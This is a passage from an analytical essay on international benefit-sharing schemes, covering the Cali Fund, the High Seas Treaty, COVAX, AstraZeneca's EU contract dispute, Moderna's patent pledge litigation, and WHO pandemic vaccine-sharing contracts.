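Companies may also have a reason that they are less keen to state. In Carbon Brief's *Revealed Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation*, a researcher involved in the negotiations suggested that industry bodies "don't want unhappy precedents to be set" on the level of funding. If one large drug company paid $10 million, campaigners could ask the next one why it hadn't. Industry groups had opposed the fund from the beginning, and within a week of the launch, *Industry groups say Cali Fund for biodiversity 'not the right approach'* (Chase-Lubitz,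 2025) reported that it had little industry support.

Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, said these complaints "would be more credible" if industry organisations encouraged large users to begin contributing (Eco-Business, *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*). Her criticism seems right for the complaint about unclear scope. A company that is unsure how much of its business depends on genetic data could make a cautious estimate and pay based on that, but apparently no large company has done so.

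Her reply works less well against the fear of paying twice, because some countries' own laws already cover sequence data and a contributor could be charged again under them. It also doesn't answer the complaint about rivals. Even a company that fully accepts the principle would be paying when its competitors don't, and changing this would probably take a law that applies to all of them.

Landry cautions that the small sum raised so far is not enough to call the mechanism a success or a failure. The fund is young, and its certificates were not ready. But contributions would have to rise by a factor of a hundred thousand to reach $1 billion a year, and there is no obvious reason to expect that unless companies gain more by paying or lose more by refusing.

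### What changed in Yerevan

Governments had a chance to make that change at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Three days before the end, the president of the conference invited ministers to settle the main open questions. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* lists them: whether the fund should start operating now or wait until governments have refined its rules, whether a company should calculate its contribution from its total revenue or only from its revenue from products that use sequence data, and whether the fund's steering committee should issue certificates straight away.

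The choice of base could matter more than the rates. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue says that only $2 billion comes from products that use sequence data. At 0.1 percent, counting only that $2 billion would cut its contribution from $10 million to $2 million. Someone would then have to check the claim product by product, which brings back a simpler form of provenance tracking. The checker would need to know whether the company used sequence data for each product, but not which country the data came from. However, a conglomerate that makes one enzyme and many tractors could fairly object to paying on its tractor revenue.

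Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries signed off on all the major negotiating texts at the closing session, in contrast to the disorderly end of COP16. The president's draft decision on sequence data, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the rates at 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue and left payment voluntary, although delegates could still amend the draft before adopting it. It put off the choice between basing payments on total revenue and basing them on particular products, and proposed a study and a new working group that would report to COP18 in 2028. It also asked governments and others what they think "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, although governments had agreed to charge for such use two years earlier.

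The draft made a little more progress on certificates. It backed annual certificates, on a trial basis, for users who pay at the indicative rates, while other donors would get only a receipt. But it left national benefit-sharing laws untouched and only asked governments what they would need to do to recognise a certificate. Until governments recognise certificates, a company that holds one could still have to pay again in Brazil or India. This is a serious gap, because the certificate is supposed to be the main thing companies get for their money.

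The draft also allowed the steering committee to pay money out before governments adopt a final formula, once the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Two or three of the biggest drug companies could supply that fairly easily, since it is 0.1 percent of their combined annual sales of roughly $150 billion.

Half of the first $150 million would go to governments of developing countries and of countries in transition to a market economy. They would share 20 percent of that half equally and 10 percent according to income, with poorer countries getting more. The other 70 percent would follow an index of each country's biodiversity. If 150 countries qualified, the equal portion would give each of them $100,000, about what countries with benefit-sharing laws now average per year from bilateral contracts. With the other portions, most countries would get considerably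 more. The other $75 million would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with nine-tenths of it reserved for those outside developed countries.

Some campaigners doubt that a common fund is a fair exchange. Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) carries a warning from the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, that the mechanism could become another route for extracting and commercialising the South's genetic resources without accountability or prior consent. Under bilateral contracts, a country can at least refuse access. With open databases and a voluntary fund, it has given up that power and has so far received nothing in return. The Nagoya Protocol's record suggests that the power to refuse was not worth much money, but communities may value it for other reasons.

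### The High Seas Treaty sends the bill to governments

No country owns the organisms that live in the open ocean, so there is no provider to sign a contract with. The treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty, took effect in January 2026. As part of its sharing duty, developed countries that join must pay into a special fund every year, whether or not any company chooses to contribute. Each country's payment equals half of what it owes towards the treaty's running costs.

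Suppose the treaty's annual budget is $10 million, and one developed country's assessed share is 10 percent. That country pays $1 million towards running costs and another $500,000 into the fund. If developed members together cover 80 percent of the budget, they owe the fund $4 million a year, even if no laboratory ever sells a product made from a deep-sea microbe.

Membership triggers the payment, and its size is based on a public budget, so there is very little to hide or dispute. The weakness is that the payment doesn't depend on the gain. If a company earned $1 billion a year from an enzyme found in the open ocean, the fund would still receive $4 million, paid by taxpayers rather than the company. Countries outside the treaty pay nothing, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

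The assessed payments are meant as a first stage. The treaty's conference of the parties can replace them with payments tied more closely to the gain, such as milestone payments, a percentage of sales, or a fee that rises with how much a country's researchers and companies use marine genetic resources. It can do this by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. A country can delay applying the new terms for up to four years, but must keep making the assessed payments in the meantime.

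This arrangement is clever because countries must pay even while negotiations continue. With seabed mining, stalling let them pay nothing for decades. But the assessed payments are small enough that a country with a large biotechnology industry might prefer to keep making them indefinitely instead of reaching an agreement.

Payments had not begun when the treaty took effect, because nobody can calculate half of an assessed share until the parties adopt a budget. The treaty gives them a year after it takes effect to hold their first meeting. Humphries (2026), in *Just and enduring benefit sharing under the Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction*, noted that the parties had yet to make key decisions about how the sharing system would work. She hopes they will regulate relationships between researchers, communities and countries as well as samples and data. Relationships may well produce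 more training and joint research than a levy would, but it is much harder to tell whether a country has kept up a relationship than whether it has paid $500,000.

Humphries also points out that several regimes now cover similar material, and which one applies depends on where the material came from. A company that uses a marine bacterium's sequence might fall under the High Seas Treaty if someone collected the sample in the open ocean, but under a national law if they collected the same species closer to shore. A single fund makes it unnecessary to track provenance for the material it covers, but when there are several funds with different rules, users have to track provenance again to know which one to pay.

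## COVAX and company pledges during Covid-19

In an epidemic, a country may need doses more than money. The COVAX scheme bought Covid-19 vaccines for many countries at once and divided them by population. Four organisations led it from 2020 to 2023: Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries; CEPI, which funds vaccine development; the World Health Organization (WHO); and UNICEF, the UN children's agency. During the pandemic, AstraZeneca also promised the European Union 300 million doses and Moderna promised not to enforce its patents, and both promises led to court cases.

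### How COVAX planned to share vaccines

By the end of 2020, 190 economies had joined COVAX. Richer members were "self-financing", meaning they paid in advance for the option to buy vaccines for their own people. Ninety-two lower-income economies would get free doses, which donors would fund through the Advance Market Commitment. COVAX would use the pooled money to sign advance purchase agreements, contracts to buy a vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked.

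COVAX aimed to secure and allocate at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for 20 percent of the population of every participating country. With a two-dose vaccine, a country of 50 million people would get 20 million doses, however rich it was. After that, the WHO and Gavi would allocate doses by a formula based on how threatened and vulnerable each country was.

Rich countries had a selfish reason to join COVAX, because nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would succeed. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-three chance, independently of the others. A country with a contract for one candidate has a 33 percent chance of getting a working vaccine, while a pool with contracts for nine has a 97 percent chance. But a country that can afford six contracts of its own already has a 91 percent chance. Its own contracts can also cover its whole population, instead of the fifth covered through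 the pool.

COVAX let its self-financing members sign such contracts anyway. Kavanagh and Singh point out in *Legal Paradigms and the Politics of Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access* that its founders did not seek enforceable agreements with governments or manufacturers. Each company decided whether to sell to COVAX, how much and when. Governments that had paid for vaccine research did not require companies to accept COVAX's allocations in return. COVAX could urge companies to sell and governments to donate their surplus, but it could not make them do so.

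### What it delivered, and when

In April 2021 COVAX still expected to have 2.2 billion doses to distribute by the end of the year. It delivered less than half of that:

| Date | Doses delivered | Estimated deaths averted in the 92 lower-income economies |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Close to 1 billion | 857,000 |
| End of 2022 | Nearly 1.9 billion | 2.7 million |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion | At least 2.7 million |

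The 2021 dose figure comes from 3ie, a research organisation that supported an independent evaluation by the consultancy Itad. The later totals come from Gavi (2023) and the closing statement Gavi issued with the WHO and the other partners.

Researchers at Imperial College London produced the estimates of deaths averted, which Gavi published. *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths* (Cullinan, 2023) explains that they fitted a model of infection and vaccination to death records from 185 countries and territories, then estimated how many more people would have died without any vaccines. This method credits COVAX with every life its doses saved, although some countries would have found other doses without COVAX. The credit seems most deserved in low-income countries, which had few alternatives and received 74 percent of their doses from COVAX during the pandemic.

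The estimates also suggest that COVAX became much more useful once it had vaccines to send, but many people had died by then. Its doses accounted for about 13 percent of the deaths that vaccines averted in the 92 economies by the end of 2021. Gavi cites an estimate that all Covid vaccines averted 13.3 million deaths there by the end of 2022, which makes COVAX's share about 20 percent over the two years. If the figures are comparable, COVAX accounted for more than a quarter of the deaths averted in 2022 alone, about twice its share in 2021.

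### Why the doses came late

**Rich countries bought first.** The High Court of Justice's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), a British judgment on the Moderna pledge, describes the early contracts. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech agreed in July 2020 to supply the United Kingdom with 30 million doses. By 9 September they had concluded exploratory talks with the European Commission about another 200 million. COVAX reached its initial goal of raising $2 billion only by November.

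High-income countries, with 1.2 billion people, ordered over 7 billion doses, or about six per person. Ordering extra was reasonable at first because some of the vaccines might have failed. But by mid-2021, Europe and North America had approved several that worked, and governments released few of the doses they had on order. Kavanagh and Singh report that Pfizer agreed to sell less than 2 percent of its supplies to COVAX. Moderna had promised COVAX 34 million doses by November 2021 and had delivered none.

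COVAX's main supplier was to be the Serum Institute of India, a private company that made AstraZeneca's vaccine. According to Devex's *Gavi seeks clarity as India eyes resuming export of COVID-19 jabs*, the Indian government halted exports of the vaccine in March 2021, during a deadly second wave. COVAX did not receive large volumes until the third quarter of the year. A stricter contract with the Serum Institute would hardly have helped, because the company could not export vaccines while its government forbade it.

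It isn't clear that the halt increased deaths overall. The Serum Institute had intended 80 percent of these vaccines for COVAX, and Imperial College's model estimates that they averted 3.6 million deaths in India in 2021, more than COVAX's own doses averted worldwide by the end of 2022. India was also vaccinating a poor population in the middle of an outbreak, which is easier to defend than holding doses for healthy young adults in Europe. But the other countries relying on the Serum Institute had no say in the decision. Export bans are most likely when every country needs the goods at once, so supply promises are least reliable in the situation they are meant for.

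Hosting a vaccine factory gives a government power over the doses only if it is willing to use that power. In 2021, millions of doses from a South African factory under contract to Johnson & Johnson went to Europe and North America while African countries waited for their orders.

COVAX's funding came late. Gavi says that COVAX had no cash reserves when it began, which limited its ability to sign early contracts. Donors had pledged $6.3 billion by April 2021 and $9.6 billion by June, but the money was slow to arrive because rich countries paid for their own vaccines first. Down To Earth, citing a report in The Lancet, noted that COVAX ended with billions of dollars unspent. Gavi attributes much of the remainder to savings from renegotiating supply contracts. That money could have bought COVAX earlier access to vaccines in mid-2020, but by 2023 buyers no longer had to wait for doses.

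**Donated doses arrived close to expiry.** Governments that keep surplus doses until they are sure they won't need them tend to donate late. In July 2021 the British Medical Journal reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands faced throwing away tens of thousands of doses that were about to expire. In December 2021 Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired AstraZeneca doses from donors, which its officials said had arrived with only weeks of shelf life left. A UNICEF official said that poorer countries had refused over 100 million doses that month, mainly because the doses would expire too soon.

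Some donors also wanted something in return. Danish journalists reported that Rwanda turned down 250,000 doses from Denmark when it became clear that Denmark hoped the donation would help persuade Rwanda to host deported asylum seekers.

### Doses and vaccinated people

Counting doses overstates how many people are protected. By the end of 2021, more than 850 million people in India had received at least one dose, and 617 million had completed the first course. If every course took two doses, India had used at least 1.47 billion doses. Dividing that by two would give 733 million people with a completed course, almost a fifth more than the actual number.

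In the United Kingdom, the mismatch comes mostly from boosters. By February 2022, 66 percent of the population had received three doses, 19 percent two and 6 percent one. This is about 2.4 doses per resident, which would have been enough to give everyone two and have about a sixth left over, yet 15 percent of residents had received fewer than two.

About a year after the first vaccine approvals, 72 percent of people in Western Europe were fully vaccinated, compared with 4 percent in Western Africa. 3ie found that COVAX's own supply was broadly equitable because it gave priority to poorer countries, but that overall vaccination coverage was not. COVAX had no control over the much larger number of doses that other buyers held. Even in the 92 lower-income economies, it supplied only about a quarter of the doses in 2021.

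Getting a vaccine from an airport into someone's arm also takes refrigerators, transport and staff. COVAX provided nearly $2 billion for this work. It also set up a reserve for people in conflict zones whom governments could not easily reach, but the reserve distributed 2.5 million doses, about one in 800 of those COVAX delivered.

By the time COVAX closed, 57 percent of people in the 92 economies had received two doses, compared with 67 percent worldwide, a much narrower gap than in 2021. The average probably overstates COVAX's contribution because it includes India, which relied largely on its own factories. Coverage was higher among health workers in lower-income economies, 84 percent of whom had received two doses. But at the end of 2021, when protection was most urgent, only one in four African health workers had completed a course.

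### AstraZeneca's "best reasonable efforts"

Unlike COVAX, the EU's contract with AstraZeneca had a named buyer, a schedule and a court that could hear a complaint. But it did not guarantee delivery. Fortune (2021) reported that AstraZeneca had to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver 300 million doses between December 2020 and June 2021.

AstraZeneca delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter, according to Medical Xpress' *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand* (2021). The European Commission began the contract's dispute procedure in March and then went to court in Brussels. It asked for an emergency order for 90 million more doses by the end of June, and started a separate case to settle what the contract required. DW reported that AstraZeneca's lawyer argued the company had committed only to trying to deliver the full volume.

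A duty to try is hard to enforce for the same reason as the promise in Schelling's example, where a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The judge could still measure AstraZeneca's efforts because the contract listed its factories. AstraZeneca had kept the output of one of them, Oxford Biomedica in Britain, for British orders, and that site produced twice as much per batch as the others. The judge compared AstraZeneca with a "normally diligent and prudent" drug company in the same crisis, and held that such a company would not have withheld its best site from the EU.

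AstraZeneca had also warranted that it had no other obligations conflicting with the contract. In the judge's provisional view, its commitments to Britain did conflict, and it had apparently broken the warranty deliberately. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) summed up the ruling as a finding that AstraZeneca "grossly and intentionally breached the agreement". This summary goes a little further than the passages the document quotes, and the judge was ruling on an emergency application, before a full hearing.

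On 18 June 2021 the judge ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 15 million doses by 26 July, 20 million more by 23 August and another 15 million by 27 September. The company would have to pay €10 for every dose it failed to deliver on time. That was more than five times the EU's price of €1.78 per dose, which a Belgian minister had briefly posted online in December 2020. The penalty meets the standard set in the first section's worked example, since it grows with the unpaid debt and would deter a default even if the company had only about a one in five chance of having to pay.

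The required number of doses was much less demanding. The judge counted the more than 40 million doses AstraZeneca had delivered since the end of March. The company had over three months to deliver the last 10 million or so, and the most it could still lose was about €100 million, not the €500 million the Commission mentioned. Both sides claimed victory, and AstraZeneca told the press it would "substantially exceed" the required total by the end of June (Cyprus Mail, 2021).

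They settled in September 2021, before the full hearing, so no court gave a final ruling on what "best reasonable efforts" required. Alliance News reported that AstraZeneca agreed to deliver 60 million doses by the end of the third quarter, 75 million by the end of the fourth, and the last 65 million in early 2022. Together with about 100 million doses from the first half of 2021, these deliveries would complete the original 300 million roughly nine months late.

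The Commission was probably in as strong a position as any buyer could expect, yet it did not get the doses when it most needed them. The lawsuit may have sped up later deliveries, and it clearly gave AstraZeneca a reason not to fall further behind. But a court can't produce vaccines, and if AstraZeneca had sent the EU more from Oxford Biomedica in early 2021, Britain would have had less.

### Moderna's patent pledge

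On 8 October 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a Covid vaccine, Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-related patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. It also offered to license the patents for use afterwards. Moderna gave up little at the time, because it had no commercial products yet.

Moderna narrowed the pledge on 7 March 2022. It promised never to enforce the patents against companies making vaccines solely for the 92 economies for which donors were funding doses through COVAX. In other countries, it wrote, supply was "no longer a barrier to access", and it expected manufacturers to respect its patents or license them on commercial terms. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told the Wall Street Journal that he didn't see why the company "should not get rewarded for the things we invented" once vaccines were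 plentiful.

Later that year Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in several countries. The two companies replied that the pledge protected them until 5 May 2023, when the WHO's emergency committee advised that Covid was no longer an international emergency. Moderna argued that the pandemic had ended at different times in different countries, and that it was over in Britain by July 2021, when Britain had more vaccine than it needed.

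Mr Justice Richards, who heard the British case, rejected Moderna's date because the pledge concerned a worldwide problem, and a reasonable reader would not expect it to lapse in one country at a time. He also rejected the argument that the pledge excluded Pfizer and BioNTech because they were already developing their own vaccine. But he found that the pledge gave no clear way to tell when the pandemic would be over. A manufacturer selling large quantities every day would need to know that fairly precisely.

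Pfizer and BioNTech lost their case for the later part of the period because of a standard notice at the end of Moderna's announcement. American companies attach these notices about "forward-looking statements" to press releases to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Moderna's notice specifically covered its stance on enforcing its patents, and warned that such statements were "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge concluded that Moderna had kept the right to change its mind at any time.

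Pfizer and BioNTech tried several ways around this:

- They argued that the pledge was an offer, which they had accepted by making vaccines. The judge applied Massachusetts law, since Moderna has its headquarters there, and found no offer and no contract.
- They argued that Moderna had waived its rights under American federal law. The judge saw at most a temporary decision not to sue, which Moderna could withdraw so long as nobody had materially changed their position because of it. Pfizer and BioNTech did not claim that they had.
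- They argued that Moderna had at least consented to their use of the patents. Here they won, but only until Moderna withdrew its consent on 7 March 2022.

The pledge therefore protected them for 17 months. Even this cost Moderna very little, because it had not asked for damages for that period. It had only reserved the right to argue that their early start should increase the damages for later sales.

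Contreras (2024), in *Moderna’s U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, thinks the judge gave the notice far too much weight. He writes that the notice exists for securities law purposes and "almost certainly played no role" in Moderna's original idea of the pledge. He thinks the pledge should have lasted another 14 months, until May 2023. He also worries that the ruling will weaken patent pledges in other industries, such as telecommunications and computing, where companies build products expecting patent owners to keep their word.

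The concern about incentives is reasonable, because companies publish pledges so that others will act on them, and a manufacturer can't safely build a factory if the patent owner can change its mind once the factory is running. The judge answered that a cautious manufacturer could have treated the pledge as an invitation to ask for a signed agreement. That seems like good advice, but it means the pledge itself promised nothing about the future.

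Contreras suggests that Pfizer could easily have shown that it relied on the pledge, since it would have charged more for its vaccine if it had expected to owe royalties. Pfizer and BioNTech did not make this argument. A small company that had entered the market because of the pledge would have had a better case, though the ruling leaves open how much it would have won. Manufacturers in the 92 economies would be wise to get a signed licence too, even though Moderna said it would "never" enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents against them.

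The pledge dispute in Britain was over by August 2025, according to Klos (2025). In a parallel case, the British courts struck down one of Moderna's two patents but upheld the other, and found that Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine infringed it. The UK Supreme Court ended that case in December 2025 by refusing permission to appeal (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025). This left Moderna free to seek damages in Britain for sales made after it narrowed the pledge. Courts elsewhere had reached mixed results on the same patents.

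### Could anything have bound the states and suppliers?

COVAX's leaders say they had to build and fund it from scratch during an emergency. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, most countries got no vaccines. COVAX gave its first doses in a lower-income country 39 days after the first vaccination in a rich one, and it reached 100 economies in the first six weeks of its global roll-out. This was fast for an organisation that had not existed a year earlier, and the emergency is a good explanation for its lack of money.

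But governments also kept doses they no longer urgently needed, which the emergency doesn't explain. Kavanagh and Singh argue that this was predictable, because COVAX needed political leaders to put foreigners ahead of their own voters and nothing obliged them to. They think governments should have compelled companies to share their technology so that each region could make its own vaccines. Unlike COVAX, that plan would have been compatible with national self-interest.

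The criticism of COVAX is convincing, but it is less clear that building factories in more regions would have worked in time. A new manufacturer needs equipment, trained staff and regulatory approval as well as freedom from patents. Moderna's pledge removed one legal obstacle but did not oblige the company to teach anyone how to make its vaccine. New factories would probably have helped most with a second or third year of vaccinations, or with the next pandemic.

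COVAX's founders could have required members to buy vaccines only through the pool. The best time to ask was early 2020, when no government knew which vaccine would succeed. But even without this rule, the United States pledged to COVAX only after President Biden took office in January 2021, and the rule might well have kept other large buyers away too. COVAX would then have had less money and perhaps no more vaccine than it did.

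Some of COVAX's weaknesses were easier to fix. A cash reserve would have let it sign contracts alongside rich countries in the summer of 2020, and more suppliers in more countries would have made India's export halt less damaging. Gavi has since planned a First Response Fund, which would have money ready when a pandemic begins, and has set aside up to $1 billion to support vaccine manufacturing in Africa. Neither depends on rich governments being generous during an emergency. Governments can also ask manufacturers to sign contracts before a pandemic starts, as the WHO has done for influenza.

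## Vaccine shares agreed in advance: the influenza framework and the Pandemic Agreement

COVAX had to ask for doses during a pandemic, when the companies and governments that held them had the most reason to refuse. For influenza, the WHO already has contracts in which vaccine makers promise it part of their output in the next flu pandemic. These contracts grew out of a dispute over bird flu.

By early 2007 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. Like other countries, Indonesia sent virus samples to a WHO network of laboratories, which tracked how the virus was changing and prepared safer versions for vaccine makers to grow. Then Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In a pandemic, richer countries would easily outbid Indonesia for it. Indonesia stopped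 sending samples, claiming sovereignty over its genetic resources, a principle the Nagoya Protocol later relied on.

This was dangerous, because scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was adapting to spread between people. But the WHO had no other good source for the strains circulating in Indonesia, and within months its member states had agreed to negotiate over benefits. In May 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework.

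### What the flu companies owe

The Framework is a resolution of the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind companies, so the Framework relies on a yearly payment and on contracts that the WHO signs with each company.

The yearly payment comes from makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the laboratory network, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025). Together they are supposed to pay a sum equal to half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total collected at $350 million. That averages about $25 million a year since payments began in 2012, which is nearly nine-tenths of the target and four times what all the governments with Nagoya-style laws report receiving each year.

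Most of the money goes to pandemic preparation, such as improving laboratories and training regulators, and it has reached 86 countries. In her *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (2026), Anne Huvos calls the Framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health. She is not a neutral judge because she runs it, but no other scheme for sharing pathogens has a comparable record of payment.

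The contracts for future products are called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2, or SMTA2. WHO's *Influenza* describes them as giving the WHO specific percentages of a company's pandemic vaccines, antiviral drugs or tests in real time, which means as the products leave the factory. A vaccine maker picks at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10 percent of its output, reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO to buy at an affordable price, supply antivirals, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The WHO can negotiate vaccine percentages between 5 and 20 percent.

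The WHO now has more than 100 SMTA2 contracts, signed with universities and diagnostics companies as well as vaccine makers. The contracts cover about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. In an earlier count, 14 manufacturers had promised about 420 million doses.

If people need two doses each, 420 million doses would protect 210 million people, or about one in forty worldwide. That would cover many of the health workers and most vulnerable people in poorer countries, but it is far below the 20 percent of each population that COVAX aimed for. The number of doses is also less certain than the percentage, because the amount of pandemic vaccine that factories can make depends mainly on how much seasonal flu vaccine the world normally buys, which was about 760 million doses in 2022. If seasonal demand fell and companies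 closed production lines, the WHO would get the same share of a smaller output.

### Nobody has tried to collect the doses

The last flu pandemic was in 2009, two years before the Framework, so the promises to supply doses have never been tested. The yearly payments do have a track record, but a company that pays a few hundred thousand dollars a year for access to a useful network has not shown that it would send a tenth of its vaccine abroad while its own government is demanding every dose. The same problem arises with the firm in the first section that pays reliably on small profits.

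The contracts should still do better than COVAX in some respects. Companies signed them before a pandemic had begun, and the share applies from the first batch, so the WHO doesn't have to wait for rich countries' surplus. A percentage is also much easier to check than AstraZeneca's "best reasonable efforts". If a contract requires 10 percent and a factory ships 10 million doses in a week, but the WHO gets only 200,000, the company is 800,000 short.

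But the WHO's remedy is arbitration, which may be no faster than the EU's lawsuit against AstraZeneca. An export ban like India's in 2021 would also block the WHO's doses, regardless of the contracts.

Other buyers are reserving capacity too. In May 2026, PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, signed an agreement under which the manufacturer CSL Seqirus will reserve a share of pandemic flu vaccine for Latin America and the Caribbean, with part of the production in Argentina. The two kinds of reservation can coexist as long as each company's promises add up to less than it can make. For the countries that PAHO serves, a factory in the region may be the safer source, because a foreign export ban couldn't stop its output.

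The WHO would also have to pay for the doses that companies have reserved instead of donated. Buying 200 million doses at a hypothetical $5 each would cost $1 billion, almost three times what the yearly payments have raised since 2012. COVAX lost its place in the queue for vaccines because its money came late, and the same could happen to the WHO.

### A fifth of production

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, extends this kind of contract beyond flu. Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return "participating manufacturers" sign contracts with the WHO.

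A pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm in international health law, triggers the obligation to share. Each participating manufacturer must then give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen. It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility depending on the company's size and nature. The WHO distributes the products according to risk and need.

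Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine by the end of 2021. A fifth of that would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered in the same period. If the companies that signed had made only half of those doses, the WHO would have received 1.1 billion, not much more than COVAX delivered. The number of doses depends heavily on who counts as a participating manufacturer and what makes a company become one. Article 12 leaves both questions to an annex, which governments have not finished.

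Countries can't sign the Agreement without the annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) notes that this is uncommon in international law, since states normally settle such details after a treaty opens for signature. Once the Agreement opens, at least 60 countries have to join before it takes effect, which could take years, according to *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025).

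Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and had until the World Health Assembly of May 2026 to finish. At the end of April, their 17-page draft still had 450 brackets marking disputed wording, according to Knowledge Ecology International (KEI, 2026), a group that campaigns on access to medicines. On 22 May the Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027. The ninth formal session, held from 2 to 13 November 2026, ended without agreement, though Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported significant progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March 2027.

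The delay has at least produced a firmer mandate. The Assembly's decision expressly covers "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", as Buder (2026) points out in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. This makes it harder for governments that would prefer voluntary commitments to propose them.

### When does a company have to sign?

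In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly from the Africa Group and a coalition called the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts. They want the annex to contain the full text of the contracts, so that a company accepts known duties when it gets access to a pathogen. The alternative is an annex that sets only minimum requirements, after which the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer.

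Delegates from developing countries know that terms left for later tend to get weaker. The WHO would be negotiating with companies one at a time, possibly in an emergency, and each company could ask for whatever concession the last one got. But the EU and other industrialised countries reasonably worry about using a single contract for everyone. A university group that wants to study a virus for a month has no vaccine production to share, and small companies may avoid the system if signing is a burden.

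In July 2026 the two sides put forward complete designs. Both include a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, recognised databases, contracts with manufacturers and a permanent identifier that follows each sample and its sequence. They differ mainly in how much control the country that found the pathogen keeps:

| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data stays | With the country or a regional body | In recognised databases, including existing open ones |
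| Who can use it | Registered users who accept the terms | Anyone who accepts the terms; some databases would also require registration |
| When a manufacturer signs with the WHO | Before it gets access | Before access, after promising to sign, or never, depending on the provider country's choice |
| Sharing outside the system | Not allowed | Allowed |

Under the federated model, a user registers once with a central catalogue, which passes each request to the country or region that holds the data. The analysis runs there, and only the results leave. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that a manufacturer also has to sign a WHO contract to donate 10 percent of its products and sell another 10 percent at cost. Critics say the federated model would slow research. The Africa Group answers that a European network for human genome data works similarly across 22 countries and responds in about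 5 to 30 minutes.

Half an hour is quick enough for an outbreak. But a company designing a vaccine would presumably need the sequence itself, and a coronavirus genome is about 30,000 letters long, which fits in a very small text file. Once one user has the sequence, the country that found the virus depends on the contract to prevent further sharing.

The EU's *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) compares the provider's choices to a traffic light. Green means the recipient accepts conditions on safety and use but owes no benefits. Orange adds a commitment to sign a WHO contract, and red means no access until the company has signed. The model also leaves countries free to share samples and sequences outside the WHO system.

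Each country can choose red, but if ten countries find the same virus and nine choose red, a company can get it from the tenth under green and owe nothing. The tenth country may have good reasons to choose green, such as wanting help from foreign scientists as fast as possible, and it has little to gain from choosing red when the others' samples are much the same. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, objects that the hybrid model allows access without any benefit-sharing conditions, which she thinks violates Article 12.

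Shashikant also objects to databases that allow anonymous access. Under the hybrid model, every user would accept terms of use, probably by clicking a box, but an open database wouldn't have to identify them. Clicking the box might create a contract, but the WHO couldn't easily enforce it without knowing who the user was. Opponents of registration see it as a barrier to research and to exchanging data between databases.

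A compromise might ask less of academic users than of companies. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary prepared for the negotiators, records that they were considering different rules for different users. It also records a fear that some users would call themselves non-commercial while producing something of commercial value. Regeneron's use of a published Ebola sequence shows that shared data can lead to something of commercial value without any dishonesty, so rules based on who downloads the data would also have to cover whoever uses it next.

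According to the same summary, the WHO's secretariat told delegates that "legally binding" terms may carry consequences within the WHO's own rules rather than being enforceable in national courts. A laboratory that broke its terms might then lose its place in the network, but a drug company that already had the sequence would have much less to lose.

### How much are the samples worth?

All of this assumes that manufacturers want access through the WHO badly enough to give up a fifth of their output. James Love, who directs KEI, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that access doesn't give reliable leverage because countries share pathogens through many channels and companies can find other sources. In 2023, the legal scholar Abbie-Rose Hampton and colleagues similarly called access and benefit-sharing a "false hope" for equity in the pandemic treaty.

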